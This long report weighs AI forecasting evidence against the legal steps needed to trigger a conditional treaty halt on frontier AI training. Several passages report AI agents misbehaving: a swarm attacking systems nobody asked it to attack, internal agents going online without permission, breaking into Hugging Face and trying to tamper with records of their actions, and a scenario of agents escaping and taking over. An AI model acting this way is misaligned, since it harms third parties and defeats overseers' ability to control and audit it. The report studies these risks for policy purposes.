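# Warning time before AI loss of control compared with the time needed to activate a treaty halt

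## What has to happen between a warning and a halt?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can regain it only at extreme cost. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. According to the report, systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

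Several proposed treaties aim to prevent loss of control by stopping the training of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Some, such as the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict training and research whether or not anyone had detected a danger. A conditional treaty would require states to halt training only after a trigger, which is a finding or event named in the treaty. Until then, the duty to halt is a dormant obligation, meaning that it binds states but does not yet require them to do anything. States may find this easier to accept because they give up little while AI looks safe. The drawback is that governments must complete any unfinished preparations after the trigger, while the danger grows.

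### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed such a treaty in TIME in late 2024. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", which Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended in *Science* that year. These are promises that take effect if frontier systems are found to have certain red-line capabilities. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to stop "any potentially unsafe training" on their territory as soon as AI came too close to loss of control. Barten left the AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), the public bodies that test advanced models, to decide how close is too close. Narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, could continue, as could general ones if the developer showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which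 Barten gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, set out a fuller version that differs from the article's in ways that affect timing. Only the pause is dormant, and the rest of the treaty would operate from the first day. Developers of any model above a set amount of training compute (the number of calculations used to train it) would have to undergo audits, and AISIs with access to the model's inner workings would test it at intervals during development. The pause also looks narrower than the article's halt. When AISIs determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use, states must ensure that development of that model stops. If five companies shared a dangerous training method, pausing the model each was developing might take five findings,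 each with its own delay.

The trigger is also ambiguous. AISIs "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows if they "determine" that it does. An institute that is not convinced a model is safe, but cannot show that it is dangerous, would stop the model under the first wording and let it continue under the second. Scholefield and colleagues review both positions without quite choosing between them. Luca Righetti wants tests so unambiguous that they would persuade policymakers to intervene, whereas Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. A treaty based on Miotti and Wasil's approach could halt training earlier, since doubt about safety would be enough.

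The treaty's drafters also have no settled definition of loss of control to borrow. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares the definitions in use and finds them too diverse to yield a common one. Under the broadest definitions, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out, a chatbot that gets around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event, and no government would halt an industry over that. But a trigger limited to misbehaving models would miss a case that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

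### From a text to a stopped data centre

First, negotiators have to agree on a text. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments had not reached that stage. They held a dialogue on AI while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The dialogue led to an agreement to keep talking and a proposal for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Some researchers propose that states start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the specific ones to later protocols. That makes the first text easier to agree on, but if the duty to halt were in a protocol, states would still have to negotiate it.

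The next step is signature. If a treaty is subject to ratification, signing it authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it is not yet obliged to carry out the halt.

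By ratifying a treaty, a state consents to be bound by it, usually after some domestic approval. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the agreement of two-thirds of the Senate. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) describes another route, the executive agreement, which Congress may authorise. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers think ratification is out of reach in the short to medium term and prefer voluntary codes and declarations. These would reduce the number of steps between a warning and a halt, but no state would be legally bound to stop.

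A treaty may not bind a state as soon as that state ratifies it. It becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, and that date can depend on how many others have ratified. A commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* explains that a state's consent does not automatically bring the treaty into force for that state. The drafters of an AI treaty could require ratification by the United States and China in particular, in which case neither would be bound until both had ratified.

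International law does not by itself give an official the power to enter a data centre and switch it off. In the United States, courts give effect to a treaty provision only if it is "self-executing", meaning it works as domestic law without further action, or if an act such as a statute has implemented it, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. A duty to stop private companies from using their own computers would very probably need implementing legislation. States can pass this legislation before they ratify the treaty, and the IAEA describes the period between signature and ratification as the time to do so.

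After the statute passes, agencies write the detailed rules, a step called rulemaking, and settle matters that the treaty leaves open. The compute thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and researchers disagree about whether to count only the initial training run or also later enhancement and use. Under the conditional treaty, the AISIs would set the number, but agencies would still have to write it into rules that companies can follow and courts can enforce, along with reporting duties for cloud providers.

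All the steps so far can happen before the trigger, and in an orderly version of the treaty they would. The rest can begin only after the trigger has been met, and the first is for one or more AISIs to recognise that it has. AISIs may be able to run the deepest tests only on models developed in their own countries, so each would have to accept the others' results. Barten's article listed China among the countries with an institute. The later paper says that China had no official national institute and that five institutions shared similar functions, so it is unclear whose finding would count there.

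Someone then has to turn the finding into a halt order. Scholefield and colleagues give the network of AISIs "authority to pause development" in their abstract, but their provisions leave states ultimately responsible for enforcement. A minister or an agency must therefore act on an institute's finding, unless a statute lets the institute give orders.

Physical shutdown is technically the simplest step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes disconnecting a whole data centre from its main and backup power, or unplugging particular chips and leaving the rest running. Cutting all the power could stop work that the halt allows. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, considers a halt under which developers would have to end frontier capabilities research but could keep serving existing models. If a data centre does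 both, or also runs computing unrelated to AI, officials need to know beforehand which machines to switch off.

The last step is verification. Inspectors can measure a site's power draw, look for heat with thermal imaging, check for on-site generators, or watch the unplugged chips through cameras. Verification can delay the halt even though it comes after chips are switched off, because a government that doubts its rival may keep its own chips running until inspectors report from the other side. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that no signatory can remotely switch off another's development, in which case a state's main reason to comply is that breaking the agreement would damage its reputation. Finke is writing about how such an agreement ends, and the drafters would need terms for that too.

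### The test

Whether all this can work depends on three lengths of time.

- W, the warning time, runs from the first sign that could justify a halt to the point after which a halt no longer prevents loss of control.
- R, the recognition delay, is the part of W that passes before the responsible body accepts that the trigger has been met.
- A, the activation delay, runs from that acceptance until training has actually stopped, and it includes every legal step that is still incomplete.

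A halt arrives in time only if

W − R ≥ A

The time left before loss of control once officials have recognised the warning (the usable warning) must be at least as long as the time they still need to stop the training. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a halt could come in time and still fail, for instance if a country outside the treaty kept training.

In a hypothetical case, the treaty is already in force, the warning time is 12 months, and recognition takes 3 months, which leaves 9 usable months. Passing the statute would take 8 months, writing the rules would take another 6, and issuing the order and shutting down the machines would take 1.

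| Months | Nothing done early | Statute passed early | Statute and rules finished early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency rules | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Order and shutdown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation delay (A) | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| Usable warning (W − R) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Result | 6 months too late | 2 months to spare | 8 months to spare |

The statute takes 8 months of legislative work in every column. Passing it before the trigger removes those 8 months from A, which counts only the work that remains. The margin can still be thin. If recognition took 6 months instead of 3, the usable warning would fall to 6 months, and a government that had passed the statute but not written the rules would be a month late. A government that had finished both could still act in time with a recognition delay of up to 11 months.

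The delays add up only when one step has to wait for another. Agencies generally cannot issue binding rules until a statute empowers them, so those two delays add up. But a legislature can work on the statute while ratification is under way, in which case only the longer of the two counts toward the total.

R and A also depend on different abilities. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Better testing could shorten R a good deal without changing A.

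An economic model of a pause between two rival powers uses a similar subtraction. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a country whose rival secretly resumes development. The time the country has to respond is the time the cheater needs to catch up, minus the delay in implementing a response. The danger in the model is a rival's lead rather than loss of control, so the figures do not carry over, but the effect of growing computing capacity probably does. Capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance that starts later takes less time to reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years. If W behaves in the same way, a treaty that would have passed the test in the year it was signed could fail it some years later, even if its terms had not changed.

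### Which interval the test needs

Most forecasts about AI do not give W, the warning time. Many of them estimate the time from today to some level of capability, which is roughly the time to the trigger. Barten, for example, suggested that human-like AI might arrive "within just a few years". Governments can use this period to ratify, legislate and write rules without urgency, which would shorten A, the time needed to activate a halt. If they don't, A stays the same however long the period lasts.

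Other forecasts concern takeoff, the transition from AI that automates much of AI research to AI far beyond human ability. Gan's scenario, which takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, covers a large part of that transition. It allows 18 months from the Automated Coder, a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This gives 18 months of warning only if the trigger is met as soon as the Automated Coder arrives and people keep control until TED-AI does.

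In Gan's scenario, progress accelerates, so reaching the halfway point on the capability scale takes about 15 months and the other half takes about 3. A trigger at the halfway point would therefore leave about 3 months before TED-AI. Catastrophe, including loss of control, could also happen before the trigger is reached, because the model treats it as possible in any month. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over a takeoff without restraint, with a quarter of the cumulative hazard in the first half of the scale. This implies roughly a 29% chance of catastrophe before the halfway trigger. Gan offers these numbers as illustrations, not estimates, but they show how one takeoff forecast can give very different warning times depending on where the treaty sets its trigger.

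W can end before anyone loses control. A halt on training does not stop a dangerous model that developers have already trained, especially if existing models may stay in service. If that model later escapes, the last useful day for a halt was some time before its training finished. Slower scenarios may have no last useful day. *Signals in the Noise* describes control being lost gradually through drift and growing dependence, and in that case a late halt might still save part of it. Barten (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, puts this kind of gradual disempowerment outside the treaty's scope, so W does have an end in most of the cases the treaty is meant to cover.

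## How much warning would a fast takeoff give?

A takeoff counts as fast if it lasts months rather than years or decades. If the trigger comes at the start, the warning time W also lasts months, and it is shorter if the trigger comes later. Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect it because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build the next ones.

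### The feedback loop and its condition

Research on AI software requires coding, which turns ideas into working experiments, and what the forecasters call research taste, the judgement to choose which experiments to run and draw the right lessons from them. When AI automates coding, experiments can run sooner, but people still have to choose them. Once AI has research taste as well, it can do all the research, and every improvement in AI software adds to the labour available for finding the next one.

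This loop does not guarantee that progress speeds up, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first and each further improvement takes more work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe the balance between the two effects with r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

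A simple version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. Call software quality S and the total effort so far E. Then

S = E^r, while E grows at a rate proportional to S

The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S/E, which equals S^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. This multiplier is below 1 exactly when r is above 1.

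Human population growth accelerated over most of history, because more people meant more ideas for growing food. According to Davidson and colleagues, the doubling that began in year 0 took 1,100 years, the one that began in 1760 took 140 years, and the one that began in 1960 took 40 years.

The table applies the formula to AI software. The first doubling takes 6 months in every row, a figure chosen only for illustration. The last column shows W if the trigger comes after the third doubling and a halt stops being useful at the fifth.

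| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The same trigger leaves 22 months of warning in the first row and less than 4 in the last. Officials could not tell from the first doubling which row they were in, and after the second they would have to distinguish 5.3 months from 6.

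The evidence on r does not settle which row is right. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of 1.4 for training image classifiers, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem-solving software. These estimates measure how much less computing a given result needs and leave out new abilities. A separate model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, which accounts for new abilities and the limited computing power available for experiments, gives an r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Under the formula above, each doubling could therefore take from 0.6 to 2.8 times as long as the last.

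Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone drives accelerating progress at about 50%. They raise it to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots build the chip factories too. They call their paper a rough research note, and the 50% figure leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. They also expect software-driven acceleration to end eventually as software approaches its limits, but that would help a treaty only if it happened before AI could escape control.

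### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan used, has turned this mechanism into a simulation with dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

- The first ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The forecasters date it mainly by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.
- The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researchers in taste and can fully automate AI research. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how far a shortage of computing power for experiments holds things up.
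- In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. It passes TED-AI, the top-expert level, and may reach superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three years. The model's estimates were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the three-year estimate much more because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, which could keep a takeoff going when software progress alone would stall.

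On these figures, if the trigger came when the Automated Coder arrived and a halt stayed useful until superintelligence, W would have a 30% chance of being under 12 months, a 30% chance of being between 12 and 36 months, and a 40% chance of being longer. These times are closer to upper limits, because systems well short of superintelligence might already be able to escape control. A trigger set before the Automated Coder would add some time.

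The forecasters had expected a faster takeoff earlier that year. Their previous model, made for the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed that each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would take about 30% less time than the last. In the median case of the December model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if improvements in taste alone drove progress. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the older model. Added computing power makes takeoff somewhat faster than these figures suggest.

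In the model, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together because some of the same parameters drive both. Among simulations in which AI outperformed the best human coders by 2027, 35% had a steeper acceleration than the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all simulations. So if AI arrives sooner than expected, governments will probably also have less time between the treaty's trigger and loss of control. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, wants to think more about this link and suspects that a late takeoff could also be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

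The forecasters say that only some of the parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates, and he does not trust it very much on arrival dates either. The model still helps show what warning time depends on, but the 30% and 60% figures are one informed person's judgement, and nobody has yet observed a takeoff to check them against.

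By August 2026 the group had added to its simulation the training run that a developer needs before a software improvement shows up in a better model, which lengthens the shortest takeoffs. For that version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Within three months, a report from inside Anthropic led the three forecasters to revise these dates sharply.

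### What METR found at Anthropic

A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

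The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

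An acceleration figure can be used to adjust a warning time but does not give one by itself. A jump in capability that would have taken 12 months at the old pace would take 6 months at twice that pace, and between 4 and 9 months across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the pace keeps rising during the jump, it would take even less time.

How much of the acceleration comes from AI matters because only that part feeds back into further acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. One such factor may be the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three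 of four measures and attributed it to those models. If most of the acceleration came from a new training method rather than automated research, progress might slow again once developers had used up the method's gains.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

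Outsiders cannot check most of this. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to estimate r. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement and on benchmarks where Anthropic's models have started to reach the maximum score.

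Even so, a doubling of overall progress would be a larger change than it sounds, for reasons that *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version.

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better software. Compute growth did not speed up, so software progress had to more than double, perhaps to 2 or 3 times its old rate.
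2. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the labour gets a boost, the boost has to be the square of the speed-up, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Keeping up the new pace after several months therefore takes still more labour, maybe 10 times the old amount.

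Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the calculation, but self-reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The calculation also depends on how much experiments matter relative to labour. If experiments mattered more than labour, the labour boost would have to be even larger, and so harder to believe.

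Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. It might take longer, mainly because AI must supply ever more labour just to hold progress at its new speed. A doubled pace in 2026 therefore does not by itself show that r is above 1.

The report also raises the question of when the warning time, W, starts. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risks were low.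 If a treaty had used a similar test as its trigger, W might have started in July or November, or might not have started yet.

### The November revision

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

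Kokotajlo and his colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (80% of a 0.9 increase is 0.72, which also gives a multiplier of about 1.7.) That put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November.

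The forecasters then tried several ways of estimating the date of the SAR. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste linearly gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters. Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending self-reported gains in labour gives mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

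The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the old model and keeping only the simulated histories that match METR's finding. Those histories are in the extreme tail of the model's simulations, so the finding is also a reason to doubt the model. When the forecasters further required an acceleration of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They describe their analysis of what went wrong as highly preliminary.

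The forecasts allow a rough calculation of W for two triggers. Suppose TED-AI arrives at the end of 2027, which is near the median for a forecaster in the middle of the 35–65% range. If the trigger is the arrival of a SAR in July or September, W is roughly 3 to 6 months. If the trigger is evidence like METR's report of early November 2026, W is about 14 months. These figures are only indications, because the difference between two median dates is not the same as the median gap between the events. Both also assume that people keep control until TED-AI arrives, which Lifland and colleagues have little confidence in. They say companies are not on track to align a SAR, meaning to make it pursue the goals the companies intend.

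Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The essay distinguishes the date a capability arrives from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. W ends at roughly that point. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could realistically pass it in 2027 but probably won't. Someone who holds this view should not use a forecast of TED-AI by December 2027 in the test as if control ended the day TED-AI arrived.

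The evidence behind the revision is also in some doubt. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that a reader looking only at released models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no change in the underlying pace. The acceleration becomes clear when the graph includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz finds METR's result unsurprising, but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so well-informed people had disagreed about the present as well as the future.

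In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Neither probability gives a value for W, because both concern whether a takeoff finishes by a certain year, not how long it lasts.

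The forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In April 2025 the group's model for *AI 2027* predicted superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028. In December 2025 the new model, with Lifland's median parameters, predicted it in December 2031. Eleven months later the forecasters expected the full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, in 2027. New evidence justifies some of this change, but in December 2025 the forecasters said that changes in their modelling had mattered more than anything they had observed. A legislature that set its schedule by the December forecast would have planned for several years, then learned within a year that it might have only one left.

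### Six to twelve months

Two people with close knowledge of the leading companies have given shorter and more concrete estimates. One is Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He wrote a well-known argument for slow takeoff. In November 2026, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described a "pretty severe risk" that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the next 6 to 12 months. He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave superintelligence within a year perhaps a one-in-three chance unless the industry slowed down.

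If the evidence available in November counts as the first sign, this implies roughly a 10% chance that W is shorter than 12 months. It provides little information about W in the other 90% of cases, in which takeover comes later or never. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano had also called takeover a high risk within three years, but does not give a number for "high". Mowshowitz (2026), summarising the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a 50% chance of disaster at full speed, but no date.

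In the cases where takeover happens within the year, W ends before the takeover. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines Christiano's scenario, in which a group of AI agents gains effective control of the company it works inside and copies itself to outside systems. Billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and later overthrow the US government. A halt would have to come before the escape, and probably before the agents controlled the company, because the company might not obey the order after that. This could be weeks or months before anyone saw a takeover. Christiano does not say how long that interval is, so 6 to 12 months is only an upper limit on W in these cases.

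Christiano argues that weak security at the leading companies means a rival could steal models or research methods during a slowdown and continue the work. According to Constantin, he expects fixing this to take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12. If governments refused to halt until their companies were secure, the security work would count towards the activation delay A, and it could take as long as the whole warning. Christiano admits that few people share the view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms while security is being fixed.

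Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the same interval for a different event. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

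Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months cannot be turned into a value for W, because he dates a capability to between March and September 2027 but gives no probability that anything will use it. He also doesn't say whether people could recover control after a botnet on that scale. It would be a disaster, but if they could still recover control, a halt would still be worth ordering. Under some treaties the botnet itself could be the trigger, in which case the 6 to 12 months would come before the warning and W would begin only when they ended. If control could not be recovered, or could be recovered only with extreme losses, the botnet would count as loss of control and the estimate would be an upper limit on W.

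Amodei's and Christiano's companies are building these systems, which gives both men access to information that outsiders lack and also an interest in how the public sees AI. Amodei argues in his essay for slowing the pace of improvement, and Christiano argues in his interview for a pause in algorithmic work. Neither offers a model that others could test, so their estimates cannot confirm the AI Futures forecasts. Their estimates are also not fully independent of those forecasts, because Christiano, like Lifland and colleagues, cited METR's finding as one reason for concern.

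### No fire alarm

These estimates all assume that there will be a first sign and that people could act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed this in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay starts with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two people who worked for the experimenters and ignored it.

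Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look to each other to decide whether something is an emergency, and each sees the others looking calm. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though smoke is better evidence of fire, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argues that no AI achievement will work as such an alarm, because some people will see each one as a sign of danger and others will see little significance in it.

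Experts may not give warning of a fast takeoff, because important inventions have often seemed distant even to the people about to make them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw one three years later.

The argument doesn't give the warning time W in months. W might be long or short, but in the worst case the recognition delay R uses up all of it, leaving no usable warning whether the takeoff takes 3 months or 30. Yudkowsky's historical examples can't show how common this is, since anyone making that case would naturally pick inventions that surprised experts.

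The autumn of 2026 offers some evidence on both sides. Several forecasters changed their minds within days of METR's report and said so publicly, which is close to what Yudkowsky thought no evidence would achieve. But Mowshowitz complains that the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months and that people should have believed it then. The forecasters who changed their minds also took the danger seriously already, while a government has to persuade many people who don't.

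A conditional treaty is in a sense an attempt to create the alarm that Yudkowsky says is missing. States would agree beforehand on what counts as a warning, so no official would have to be the first to call for a halt. But agreeing on a trigger may not settle whether it has been met. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a specific multiple of a past rate, which is more precise than most proposed triggers, yet by November 2026 the company and an outside reader still disagreed about whether it had been crossed.

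## How much warning would gradual progress give?

Most researchers who expect a long warning think AI will keep improving, but at a pace set by other factors, such as the supply of computing power for experiments or how slowly organisations change. A shortage of computing power would delay dangerous AI itself, while slow organisations would delay only its use, which may do little to lengthen W, the warning time.

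### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known version of the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did, and that it is not like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They argue that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

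In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position after a year and a half of rapid advances. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to be building tests for it. But they still hold that how fast society is transformed will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years.

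They treat such a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, and next ask whether drug testing could itself become faster, for instance through computer simulation. People can therefore shorten the delay, and in medicine they would like to. The three do not estimate in the essay how many years any of this would take. They also do not argue for a halt, since they expect capable models to stay widely available and put more weight on making society resilient.

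How much this helps a treaty depends on where control is lost. Slow adoption would give years of warning if AI could do serious harm only after banks, hospitals and armies relied on it. But companies use their most capable systems internally first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. None of this required anyone outside OpenAI to adopt anything. So for loss of control, the bottlenecks on AI research matter most.

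### Erdil's estimates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases a longer forecast on those research bottlenecks. In the November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil traced their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI systems use a fixed stock of chips and data so much more efficiently that something like ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil thought this perhaps 10–20% likely over the next three years, because he did not think the evidence was strong enough to justify a higher estimate.

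Erdil still expects progress, including AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both debaters agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that society needs a workable plan either way.

Erdil's dates have moved, as the fast forecasters' dates have. Patel's April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would mean about 2055. Erdil now gives a 2040 median for full automation. The expected date seems to have come forward by about 15 years in 19 months, though the comparison is rough because AGI (artificial general intelligence) and full automation may not be quite the same milestone. Other forecasts have been too early. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) recalls that the main risks in the loud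 safety debates of 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. That is a reason to distrust confident short forecasts, but it is weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last once it began.

### Running out of experiments

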